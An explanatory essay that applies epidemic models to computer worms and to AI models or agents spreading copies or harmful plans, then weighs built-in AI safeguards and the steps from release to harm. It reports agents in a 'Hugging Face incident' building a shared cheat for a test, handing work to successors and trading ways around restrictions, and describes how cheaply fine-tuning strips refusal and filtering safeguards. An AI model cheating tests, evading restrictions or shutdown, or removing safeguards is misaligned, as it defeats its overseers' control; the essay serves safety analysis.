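Self-sustaining copies of an AI model multiply only if they start new copies faster than people shut old ones down. Epidemiologists have used the same kind of balance since 1927, when William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a mathematical theory of epidemics, and computer scientists later applied it to computer viruses and worms. Anyone applying it to AI has to specify what passes from one host to the next, which could be a model's weights, a piece of text, or nothing.

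### The basic epidemic model

The simplest version divides a population of N people into those who can catch the disease (S, for susceptible), those who have it and can pass it on (I, for infected), and those who have recovered and can't catch it again (R). In the notation of *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms*, the number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

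The first term counts new infections. β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everybody else were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N of the population is susceptible, so each infected person causes βS/N new infections a day, and all of them together cause βSI/N. The second term counts recoveries. γ is the fraction of infected people who recover each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

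Suppose β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1 in a city of a million people, 100 of whom are infected. They cause about 30 new infections a day while 10 of them recover. The number of infected people therefore grows by 20% a day and doubles about every three and a half days.

Each person in this example is infectious for 10 days and infects 0.3 people a day, which makes three new cases. This is the basic reproduction number, the average number of cases that one case causes when nobody is immune:

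R0 = β/γ = 0.3/0.1 = 3

If two-thirds of the city is already immune when the disease arrives, two out of three of those infections fail. Each case then causes only one more, and the disease cannot grow. In general, the share of people who must be immune to prevent an outbreak is

1 − 1/R0 = 1 − 1/3 ≈ 67%

For measles, with a commonly quoted R0 of 12 to 18, the threshold is between 92% and 94%.

*On COVID-19 Modelling* explains that the herd immunity threshold applies before an outbreak and can't be used to predict where an outbreak will stop. If nobody is immune at the start and R0 is 3, the number of infected people peaks when 67% of the population has caught the disease. But people infected at the peak still infect others, and about 94% of the population eventually catches it.

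As Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) point out in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, R0 depends on people's behaviour and surroundings as well as on the germ. The same virus can therefore have a higher R0 in a crowded city than in scattered villages.

### Viruses on floppy disks

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted the model to computer viruses. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, compare the theory with six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs. An infected computer passes the virus on at a "birth rate", usually through a shared floppy disk, and people find and remove the virus at a "death rate". These rates correspond to β and γ. Unlike a person who has had measles, a cleaned computer can catch the same virus again. A virus that spreads faster than people remove it therefore settles at a steady level instead of dying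 out.

The records did not show the exponential increase in computer viruses that some people at the time expected. Fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had turned up in a real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to viruses that were below the epidemic threshold, meaning that they spread too slowly to outpace removal. Even the successful ones took months or years to become common. People mostly swapped disks with the same few colleagues, so a virus often reached computers that already had it. In early 1992, news stories predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe the disks of up to millions of computers on 6 March. IBM's researchers estimated that it would wipe about as many disks as would fail that day from ordinary hardware faults.

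Changes in computers affected the viruses more than antivirus software did. The Brain virus spread through the floppy disks that people used to start their PCs, and it faded once PCs had hard disks. Viruses that infected program files declined sharply after Windows 3 became popular, because Windows often refused to start on an infected machine. Owners had to fix the problem before they could get back to work, even if they didn't know a virus had caused it. Viruses that let Windows run normally kept spreading.

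### From the Morris worm to Slammer

A worm can spread without anyone swapping a disk. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first famous one in November 1988. Abdelaz and Wahba (2002) write in *System Dynamic Model for Computer Virus Prevalence* that it invaded hundreds of computers in less than a day, though a common rough estimate is 6,000, or a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris had programmed the worm to check whether a computer was already infected, but to ignore the answer one time in seven. Computers filled up with copies and slowed down until they were useless.

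The Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July 2001, doubling about every 37 minutes. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted an epidemic equation to its spread. The equation assumes that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, and Code Red came close to this because it tried internet addresses at random. Growth is exponential at first, then slows as more of the worm's attempts reach computers that are already infected.

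Slammer, also known as Sapphire, was far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the worm's first minute on 25 January 2003, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes. The worm was only 376 bytes long, about as much text as a short paragraph, so it fitted into a single packet, the unit in which data crosses the internet. An infected computer could send the next packet without waiting for a reply.

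These details are enough for a rough estimate of β. In the early phase, each infected computer tried about 4,000 addresses a second. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable computers, so

β ≈ 4,000 × 75,000 ÷ 4.3 billion ≈ 0.07 new infections per second

This gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.07, or about 10 seconds. The measured time was slightly shorter, perhaps because more than 75,000 computers were vulnerable.

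A computer recovers when somebody removes the worm, which nobody can do in seconds. If an infected computer stayed infected for an hour, the measured doubling time implies an R0 of nearly 300, so about 99.7% of the vulnerable computers would have had to be immune to prevent the outbreak. Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that this did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer already had the worm.

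A computer becomes immune to a worm when somebody repairs the flaw that the worm uses. Microsoft had released a patch months before Slammer spread, which protected computers from Slammer but not from worms that used other flaws. Restarting a computer removed Slammer, which existed only in working memory, but an unpatched computer could catch it again within minutes.

### Where computers depart from the model

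White later warned, in *Biologically-Inspired Design*, that engineers should take care when they apply biological ideas to computers. Slammer shows one reason why: its copies slowed each other's spread by clogging the network with traffic, whereas people with flu do not obstruct each other in this way. If it had kept growing as the simple model predicts, it would have reached 90% of 75,000 computers in under three minutes, but the clogging made it take longer. Slammer carried no destructive code, and the clogging caused most of the harm, including cancelled flights and cash machines that stopped working.

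Computers can also be more alike than people. Age, health and past infections make some people harder to infect than others, which tends to slow an epidemic once it has reached the most susceptible. Every computer that Slammer infected had the same flaw in its Microsoft database software, so the same packet worked on all of them. This uniformity also helps defenders, because one patch works on every computer with the flaw.

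The assumption of random mixing suits a worm that picks addresses at random, but not a virus that travels by email, because some people exchange email with far more contacts than others. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied networks in which most computers have few links and a few hubs have an enormous number. Their spreading rate λ is the rate of infection across a link divided by the rate at which people clean infected computers.

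If every computer has about six links, a virus needs a λ of roughly 1/6 to persist. On a very large scale-free network with the same average number of links, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold at all. Hubs catch the virus easily, pass it to many others, and soon catch it again after somebody cleans them. But a virus with a low spreading rate persists at a very low level. For small λ, the infected share of the network is about

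2e^(−1/(3λ))

which is 7% when λ is 0.1 and only about 0.25% when λ is 0.05. This could explain why real viruses often survived for months after antivirus software could remove them, yet reached only a tiny fraction of computers.

Alun Lloyd, who studied the same problem with Robert May, told eWeek's *Under the Microscope* that the result came from a model in which infected computers could catch the virus again. That assumption is reasonable for computers that people clean without patching, but not for diseases that leave people immune. In *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010), Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues later gave an outbreak threshold for any network. It depends on the properties of the virus and on the network's largest eigenvalue, a number calculated from the pattern of links. Large hubs raise this number and make an outbreak easier to start.

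In uneven networks, a figure such as 67% is a poor guide to protection. Protecting a small number of hubs can stop the virus, but patching computers at random may miss them. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey, cites a model of a growing network in which immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to stop the spread.

### What would spread in the AI case

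An AI model that copied itself from machine to machine would have vastly more to move than a worm does:

| | Computer worm | Model weights | Instruction passed between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 376 bytes for Slammer | About a terabyte for a very large model | A few thousand bytes |
| Host | A computer with the right flaw | A machine with enough fast memory | An agent that reads the text and acts on it |
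| Recovery | Somebody removes the worm | Somebody stops the copy and deletes the file | The agent drops the plan, or somebody resets it |
| Immunity | A patch | Better security on the machine | Training or filters, which may fail |

The weights of Mistral's Large 4 are about 2.8 billion times the size of Slammer. Even if each copy immediately found a suitable machine and sent its weights there over a one-gigabit line, the number of copies could only double every 2.3 hours, about a thousand times more slowly than Slammer. This would still be faster than any human epidemic. Data centres have much faster connections, and at 100 gigabits a second the transfer takes 84 seconds.

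The shortage of hosts is therefore a stronger limit than the transfer time. Slammer needed so little memory that almost any computer with the flaw could run it, but Large 4 needs an eight-chip server. The owner of such a server probably bought it to run something else, and will notice when that stops working. Like the viruses that stopped Windows from starting, a large model would disturb its host too much to stay hidden. A smaller model could run on more machines and would be easier to overlook, though it would usually be less capable. An agent that rents its own servers avoids the problem, but has to pay for them.

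The epidemic model fits leaked weights even less well when people do the copying. Someone who downloads the file from a website doesn't first have to come into contact with another person who has it. Immunity in two-thirds of a population can protect the other third from a disease, but if two-thirds of people refused to download a leaked model, the rest could still get it just as easily.

An instruction that passes from one AI agent to another is much more like a worm. A page of text is about 3,000 bytes, less than Code Red's 4,000. The weights don't need to move, because the agent that receives the text already has a model to interpret it. Kephart et al. (1995), in *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses*, expected that "intelligent agents" on well-connected networks would soon be "an extremely fertile medium" for new viruses. Their prediction was premature, but their description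 fits today's agents well.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts the epidemic model to AI agents. The hosts are sessions, in which an agent works on a particular task. A session is exposed when it receives a harmful plan and infected when it adopts the plan, and an infected session can pass the plan on. A session recovers if the agent corrects itself or if somebody isolates or resets the session. The language model's weights don't change, so other sessions of the same model can remain unaffected. Recovery doesn't bring lasting immunity, as it does with measles, so a session can be infected again, like a computer that has been cleaned of a worm but not patched.

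An outbreak can start without an attacker if one agent comes up with a harmful plan by itself. Suppose that the chance of this is one in a million each time an agent makes a decision. If 10,000 agents each make 100 decisions, and the decisions are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Whether the plan then spreads depends on how many other sessions it reaches and how often they adopt it. If all sessions are alike, Wu and colleagues' formula is

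R0 = dq

where d is the number of sessions to which an infected session passes the plan before it recovers, and q is the chance that each one adopts it. If d is 4 and q is 0.2, R0 is 0.8. The average outbreak then infects 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five sessions including the first, before it dies out. If q rises to 0.3, R0 is 1.2 and an outbreak may keep growing.

Experiments have shown that harmful instructions can pass from agent to agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that a few agents do most of the spreading. But R0 for deployed agents depends on how they communicate and how quickly anyone intervenes, so Wu and colleagues say it has to be estimated for each deployment. They do not claim to have observed a self-sustaining outbreak.

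*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade in financial markets, calculates the reproduction number as a similar product, so halving the number of agents that each one can reach lowers it as much as halving the chance that they adopt the instruction. On a forum where 1,000 agents read every post, each agent reaches 999 others, so the chance of adoption would have to stay below about 0.1% to keep the reproduction number under one. It is hard to imagine training a model to be that reliable, so limiting which posts each agent reads looks more practical. If all the agents use the same model, they also share its weaknesses, much as the computers that Slammer infected shared a flaw.

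According to the same study, harm can spread through a market even when only one agent has been compromised. If that agent posts false news, others may trade on it and move the price, and still others may react to the price. These other agents are all doing their jobs correctly, so there is no infection to remove from them.

### Evidence from deployed agents

The message board in the Hugging Face incident is the clearest case so far, outside studies of contagion, of agents adopting a harmful plan from other agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget ran low. The plan therefore continued after the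 session in which it began, which did not require copying model weights.

The number of agents that joined in is not a sound basis for calculating a reproduction number, because nobody has established how they found the board. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents may have had an unnoticed way to communicate, received the same information at the start, or discovered the board independently. The agents also faced the same test, so they may have acted alike without influencing one another, just as guests who eat the same bad fish can all fall ill without infecting each other.

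Wu and colleagues examined 14 publicly documented setups for running agents to see whether hidden communication was at least plausible. In one setup, two supposedly separate runs could exchange data over a shared network. In another, each run had its own network, and the same kind of exchange failed. The number of contacts between agents therefore depends partly on how engineers configure the system, which is easier to change than the contacts between people.

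A shared board is like a contaminated well. People with cholera can pollute water that others drink later, without ever meeting them, so closing the well may do more than treating each patient. But if a board is closed, agents can move to another one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also used a public wiki as a message board. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the wiki's history that found about 18,000 posts from agents calling themselves OpenAI systems, some of which exchanged answers and ways around restrictions.

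Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides more data on ordinary communication. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and within 72 hours it claimed 1.5 million registered agents, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identifies 10,323 cascades on the site, almost all of them phrases or memes that agents repeated. Most were small. Under the fitted distribution, cascades of at least a given size were about 37 times as common as those at least ten times that size. Seeing a phrase more often made an agent more likely to repeat it, but each further exposure had a smaller effect.

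*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month. Hostile posts early in a discussion made hostile replies more likely, but agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually stopped replying. This is a hint that the agents had some equivalent of recovery from an infection. It is weak evidence about whether they would pass on a plan to attack something, since repeating a phrase or an angry tone is much easier than carrying out a plan.

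It's also hard to tell contagion from other causes on Moltbook. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that a reply shows only that two posts are connected, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) notes that nobody can fully verify how far the agents act on their own. Some of the similarity between agents comes from shared instructions. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how each agent fetches a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows its instructions, which include taking part in discussions.

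That central file could spread a harmful instruction faster than contagion would. Anyone who altered it could reach every active agent within about half an hour, without agents passing the instruction to one another. The epidemic threshold would be irrelevant, because agents that ignored the instruction would not protect the rest. But the site's owner could stop the spread by correcting that one file.

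### Agents that stay where they are

An AI agent can also attack many computers without infecting any of them. In the Hugging Face incident, the models stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so the number of affected servers doesn't show how many copies of a model were running. If the number of agents is fixed, the total number of victims grows roughly linearly, because the victims don't attack other computers.

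Linear growth can be fast. If 1,000 agents each break into one computer a day, they reach 1,000 computers on the first day and 10,000 by the tenth. A worm that starts on one computer and doubles every day has infected only about 1,000 by the tenth day, and overtakes the agents on the fourteenth. A developer that can start thousands of agents at once can therefore face a large and sudden problem even without contagion.

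The remedies also differ. Patching a computer against a worm helps protect other computers, because the patched one can't pass the worm on. But when agents attack from a central place, a patch protects mainly the computer it is installed on, and the agents can move on to the next target. Stopping the model ends all the attacks at once, unless the agents have left behind something that works without them. For example, switching off the Anthropic model that published a malicious software package would not have removed the package from the systems it had reached.

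## Safeguards built into the thing itself

A built-in safeguard is part of the dangerous thing and travels with every copy, so it doesn't depend on people acting in time, as patching computers and shutting down models do. Biologists tried this in the 1970s with bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. AI developers are now trying to build models that stay safe no matter who uses them.

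### Bacteria that die outside the laboratory

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might infect people, and in 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They recommended physical containment and biological containment, which means growing the DNA in organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

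The usual host was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues at the University of Alabama in Birmingham set out to cripple it, and named their strain χ1776 after the bicentennial of American independence. It cannot make diaminopimelic acid, which it needs for its cell wall and which is scarce in the human gut. Without the acid, the cell keeps growing until it bursts. An early version survived by covering itself in slime, so the team removed that ability too. χ1776 also cannot make one of the building blocks of DNA, and bile and sunlight kill it easily.

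The National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved χ1776 in 1976 for experiments that required a high level of biological containment. The NIH guidelines, in *Appendix I. Biological Containment*, count two things as escape: the host survives outside the laboratory, or it passes the foreign DNA to another organism. For high containment, fewer than one cell in 10⁸ may keep the DNA going in either way, in tests designed to imitate the natural environment. A litre of dense culture holds roughly 10¹² cells, so the limit is

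10¹² cells × 1/10⁸ = 10⁴ cells

or 10,000 possible escapes from one litre.

How much these survivors matter depends on why they survived. A cell that survived by luck will probably die soon, but one that regained a missing ability through mutation will pass it on to its descendants. In ideal conditions, those descendants could number a trillion after 40 doublings, or about 13 hours. The NIH therefore also asks for measurements of how stable the weakening traits are, and sometimes for tests in which animals or human volunteers swallow the bacteria.

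Combining safeguards helps a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose that one safeguard fails in one cell in a million, and so does another. Both fail together in

1/10⁶ × 1/10⁶ = 1/10¹²

of the cells, or about one cell in the litre. Later strains did better still. In 2015 teams at Harvard and Yale made *E. coli* that depend on synthetic amino acids, which do not occur in nature. In tests of the best Yale strains, none of about 100 billion cells managed to grow without them.

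χ1776 was so feeble that it was a nuisance to work with. As evidence grew that ordinary K-12 rarely survived outside the laboratory either, the NIH relaxed its rules, and most researchers went back to sturdier strains. People tend to abandon a safeguard that makes their work harder once they are free to choose.

### Machines that wait for instructions

In the 1990s Ralph Merkle proposed a similar idea for nanotechnology. In his "broadcast architecture," a central computer sends instructions to all the assemblers at once, perhaps as pressure waves through the liquid around them, whereas Drexler had given each assembler its own tape of instructions. Assemblers without tapes are simpler to build, and they stop when they no longer receive the signal, so one that drifted away could not copy itself and start grey goo.

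A hosted AI model also depends on a centre that its developer controls. Merkle's machines operate away from the centre that holds their instructions, whereas a hosted model's weights stay at the centre and only its answers are sent out. The programs that OpenAI's agents ran on Hugging Face's servers are closer to Merkle's design, since models elsewhere directed them. Downloaded weights are more like an assembler that carries its own instruction tape.

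*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to give people part of a model without letting them run it independently. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own server, so that users would need the server for every answer. This would slow the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. A developer could also make the model run only on particular secure hardware, though few users have it.

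The option most like Merkle's is to publish the model in encrypted form. Only the developer could encrypt the questions put to it, so the file would be useless without a signal from the developer. But current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Mistral's Large 4 has more than 10,000 times as many. Casper and colleagues see all three arrangements as possible steps towards full release, during which a developer could watch for problems. They expect the last two to suit only niche uses.

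### Refusing and not knowing

Companies that host models usually add filters that check requests and answers. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave these filters out, so a safeguard has to be in the weights to come with every copy.

The most common safeguard built into a model is refusal training, in which developers train a finished model to decline dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge it needs to answer them. Other methods, known as unlearning, try to suppress the knowledge itself. One of these, circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous subjects, but not harmless ones, disrupt its internal processing. Anyone who holds a model's weights can generally weaken these safeguards by training it further.

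Filtering the training data is a more thorough approach, because the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. First, a program searched each document for words on a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase contained too few to need another look.

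The stricter filter removed every document the search had flagged, or 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A less strict version sent the documents flagged in the final phase to a small AI classifier, which reduced the share removed there to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, when random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model does not see the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no apparent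 decline.

The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This was more than ten times as long as the earlier safeguards had lasted. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text, as a well-meaning user might do, quickly weakened circuit breaking but had no effect on the protection from filtering.

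A filtered model is somewhat like χ1776, except that it depends on outside knowledge rather than a nutrient. χ1776 dies because its surroundings lack that nutrient, but the facts missing from a model may be in a library or on the internet. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. It matters more if finding and understanding the passage is the difficult part.

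| Safeguard | What keeps an escaped copy safe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| χ1776 | It lacks a scarce nutrient | A mutation, or a transfer of DNA to a healthier bacterium |
| Broadcast architecture | It receives no instructions | Somebody else builds a transmitter |
| Refusal training | It declines to use what it knows | Further training |
| Filtered training data | It does not know enough | Somebody supplies the missing knowledge |

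Filtering also seems to work best against dangers that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does little about general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no special facts. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results vary with the method too. Casper and colleagues cite an ineffective attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

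### How long the safeguards last

Developers of safeguards often report that their methods survive thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best last only several hundred when other researchers test them. The outside tests are the better guide because an attacker may use a method the designer didn't anticipate.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, found that attacks could overcome refusal in all 21 open-weight models it tested, including five with extra defences. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. The most harmful result for each model was above 0.74.

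Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens when an attacker continues harmful training for longer. Of the 15 defences they reviewed, some try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, much as χ1776 bursts when it grows in the wrong place. The team tested six defences on four models, with three settings for each pair. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release.

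Some of the defences were still useful. On one model, one defence kept harmful answers rare throughout, and in several runs the model became less capable as it became more harmful. But Zloczower and colleagues point to a disadvantage that better engineering may not remove. The defender has to finish the safeguard before release, and the attacker can then study it and decide how much effort to put in.

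Filtering training data has held up better than these methods, and may work even better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), the researchers removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual words and phrases, not whole documents, so that the rest of a useful text could stay. A model trained on unfiltered data could match their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Restoring the medical ability took 13 times as much text after filtering as after a leading unlearning method.

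The newest result is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers typically publish the weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected their other predictions. But restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 of computing, even for the largest, 3-billion-parameter model.

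Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the necessary data were already at hand. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because ten thousand steps is long only compared with a few hundred. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the model's original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that this is not very much in absolute terms.

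Restoring a larger model may cost more. In the protein study, restoring the largest model took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing as restoring one a twentieth of its size. Larger models in that study also needed a larger share of their original training to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found the opposite. Part of the difference may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Even if the price rose a hundredfold, to $8,000, it would deter a curious amateur but not a well-funded group.

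Suitable data could be a bigger obstacle than computing. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But for viral proteins, most of the data is already public. Restricting the most dangerous data might still help where it is not yet public, because Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned little about an excluded family of viruses from related viruses.

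These experiments show that present safeguards take few resources to remove, but none of them measured whether anyone could cause harm with the restored model. They used test scores, mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones.

### Mutation and deliberate change

Safeguards in living things can fail without anyone tampering with them. The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, and vaccinated children can pass it to others, who may become immune too. But where many people are unvaccinated, the virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. In 2020 viruses descended from the vaccine paralysed more than 1,000 people, while wild polio paralysed 140. The following year health agencies began using a redesigned vaccine whose weakening mutations are harder to reverse. It has also caused such outbreaks, but much less often.

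The polio virus recovers because it makes copying errors, and the errors that help it spread become more common. Selection does not always make a virus more harmful. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because a rabbit that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and pass it on.

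A file of weights does not change in this way. Computers check for copying errors, so the millionth copy is normally identical to the first. Even if a few numbers did change by accident, the altered file would be no better at spreading. A model that refuses a request will be just as likely to refuse it after a million people have copied it, unless someone changes the model.

But a number such as one in 10⁸ has no real counterpart for AI. It describes how often cells escape by chance, and cells do not try to defeat the safeguard. With AI, the relevant measure is the effort that removal takes, and only one person has to make that effort. Suppose that 1,000 people try to remove a safeguard and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

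1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

If someone removes a model's safeguards and publishes the altered file, everyone else can download it. A bacterium also needs to mutate past its safeguards only once, but its descendants still have to survive and compete, while the altered model needs only people who want it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

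Combining safeguards also helps less when someone is removing them deliberately. The chance that two independent safeguards in a bacterium both fail is the product of two small probabilities, so adding the second could make escape a million times less likely. Someone attacking a model can remove one safeguard and then the other, so the total effort may be little more than the sum of the two. A second safeguard is still worth adding, but it might only double the attacker's work.

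Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to their own purposes, and that standard tests may miss the change. This is the nearest thing to random mutation in AI, because the loss of safety is a side effect. The Wikipedia test suggests that filtering protects well against this kind of accident, though it is weaker against a determined attacker.

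The NIH sensibly did not extend its approval of a bacterial strain to modified versions, and anyone who made a substantial change had to submit complete new test results. No comparable rule covers everyone who retrains an open-weight model, and testing thousands of altered versions would be difficult even if one did.

An AI agent could also alter itself if it had access to its own weights and enough computing power to retrain them. If agents copied themselves and changed the copies, those that earned the most money or best avoided shutdown would leave the most successors. AI would then undergo variation and selection much as pathogens do, and safeguards that hindered copying would tend to disappear even if nobody set out to remove them. This remains hypothetical, and for now people do the selecting when they choose which version of a model to download.

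Exact copying also affects how long a released model stays dangerous. A virus can evolve around the immunity people acquire, but an unmodified model cannot adapt to new defences. The software flaws it learned about during training become less useful as people patch them, although someone with a copy can train it on newer flaws or let it look them up. An unmodified model also keeps its original safeguards, even if developers later invent better ones.

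## From release to harm

Most dangerous technologies do harm only after further steps beyond their release, and an attempt to use them can fail at any step. Stealing a bomb design or removing an AI model's safeguards does not by itself hurt anyone. A contagious virus is different because, once it has infected one person, it can make that person ill and spread to the next without anybody choosing to use it.

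| What is loose | What it still needs in order to do harm |
|---|---|
| Contagious virus | People who can catch it |
| Bomb design | Uranium or plutonium, people who can build the bomb, and a way to deliver it |
| Model weights | Chips and a user with a harmful aim, and often materials and practical skill as well |
| Running AI agent | Chips, tools and a target it can reach |

Like a virus, an AI agent can do harm without anyone intending it. Leaked weights are more like a bomb design, because someone has to use them before they can do harm.

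### Aum Shinrikyo and practical skill

Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack of 1993 was one of several attempts at a biological attack. The cult had thousands of members and spent years on these weapons, but there is no record of anyone dying from them. It did kill more than 20 people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995, most of them on the Tokyo underground, and injured thousands. It had hoped to kill far more, but the factory it built to produce sarin by the tonne never worked properly, and the cult used an impure batch and a crude means of release in the underground attack.

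The cult's scientists failed even though they could read the published literature. Much laboratory and industrial work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work, usually alongside someone who already knows how. A secret group has trouble getting this knowledge because its members can't ask outside experts what went wrong. An open-weight model might ease that problem, since people can ask it questions in private.

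Aum is only one case, and the cult was badly run. A calmer group with the same scientists might have got further, so Aum's failures don't establish how high the barrier is.

As with the stages of an AI model's escape, the number of steps matters as well as their difficulty. If a project has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success and no second attempts, the chance of completing it is about 3%. If an AI model raises the chance of success at one step to 90%, the chance of completing the project rises to only about 6%. If it raises all five to 90%, the chance of completion is about 59%. But if one hands-on step stays at 5%, the chance of completion can't exceed 5%, however much the model helps with the others. Whether a model makes such a project much more dangerous therefore depends largely on how much it helps with the hardest step.

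### Help through other technologies

A model can help a user through another technology as well as by giving advice. In biology, people used to separate the worry that language models might help novices do what experts already can from the worry that specialised biological models might help experts design something worse. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents blur this division, because they can operate, alter or build the specialised models for people who could not do so alone.

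They tried a small version of this. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to restore part of an ability that the developers of an open biological model had deliberately left out. The work took a weekend, and the agent never refused. The improvement was not statistically significant on examples that were not used in training. The three also consider the present risk low because better public models exist.

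Someone would still have to turn a design into a physical thing, so Righetti and colleagues want stronger checks at that point. Data may be another obstacle. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train, while the collection of protein structures it learned from had cost about $12 billion.

Digital harm involves fewer steps. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent found working passwords or keys that someone had left exposed on the internet, and other agents continued from there. They needed no materials, and a language model could supply all the skill involved.

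### The novice trial

The largest public test of how much models help with hands-on biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and split them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

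The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on five harmless tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The only instruction they received was safety training and a short course on using language models, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

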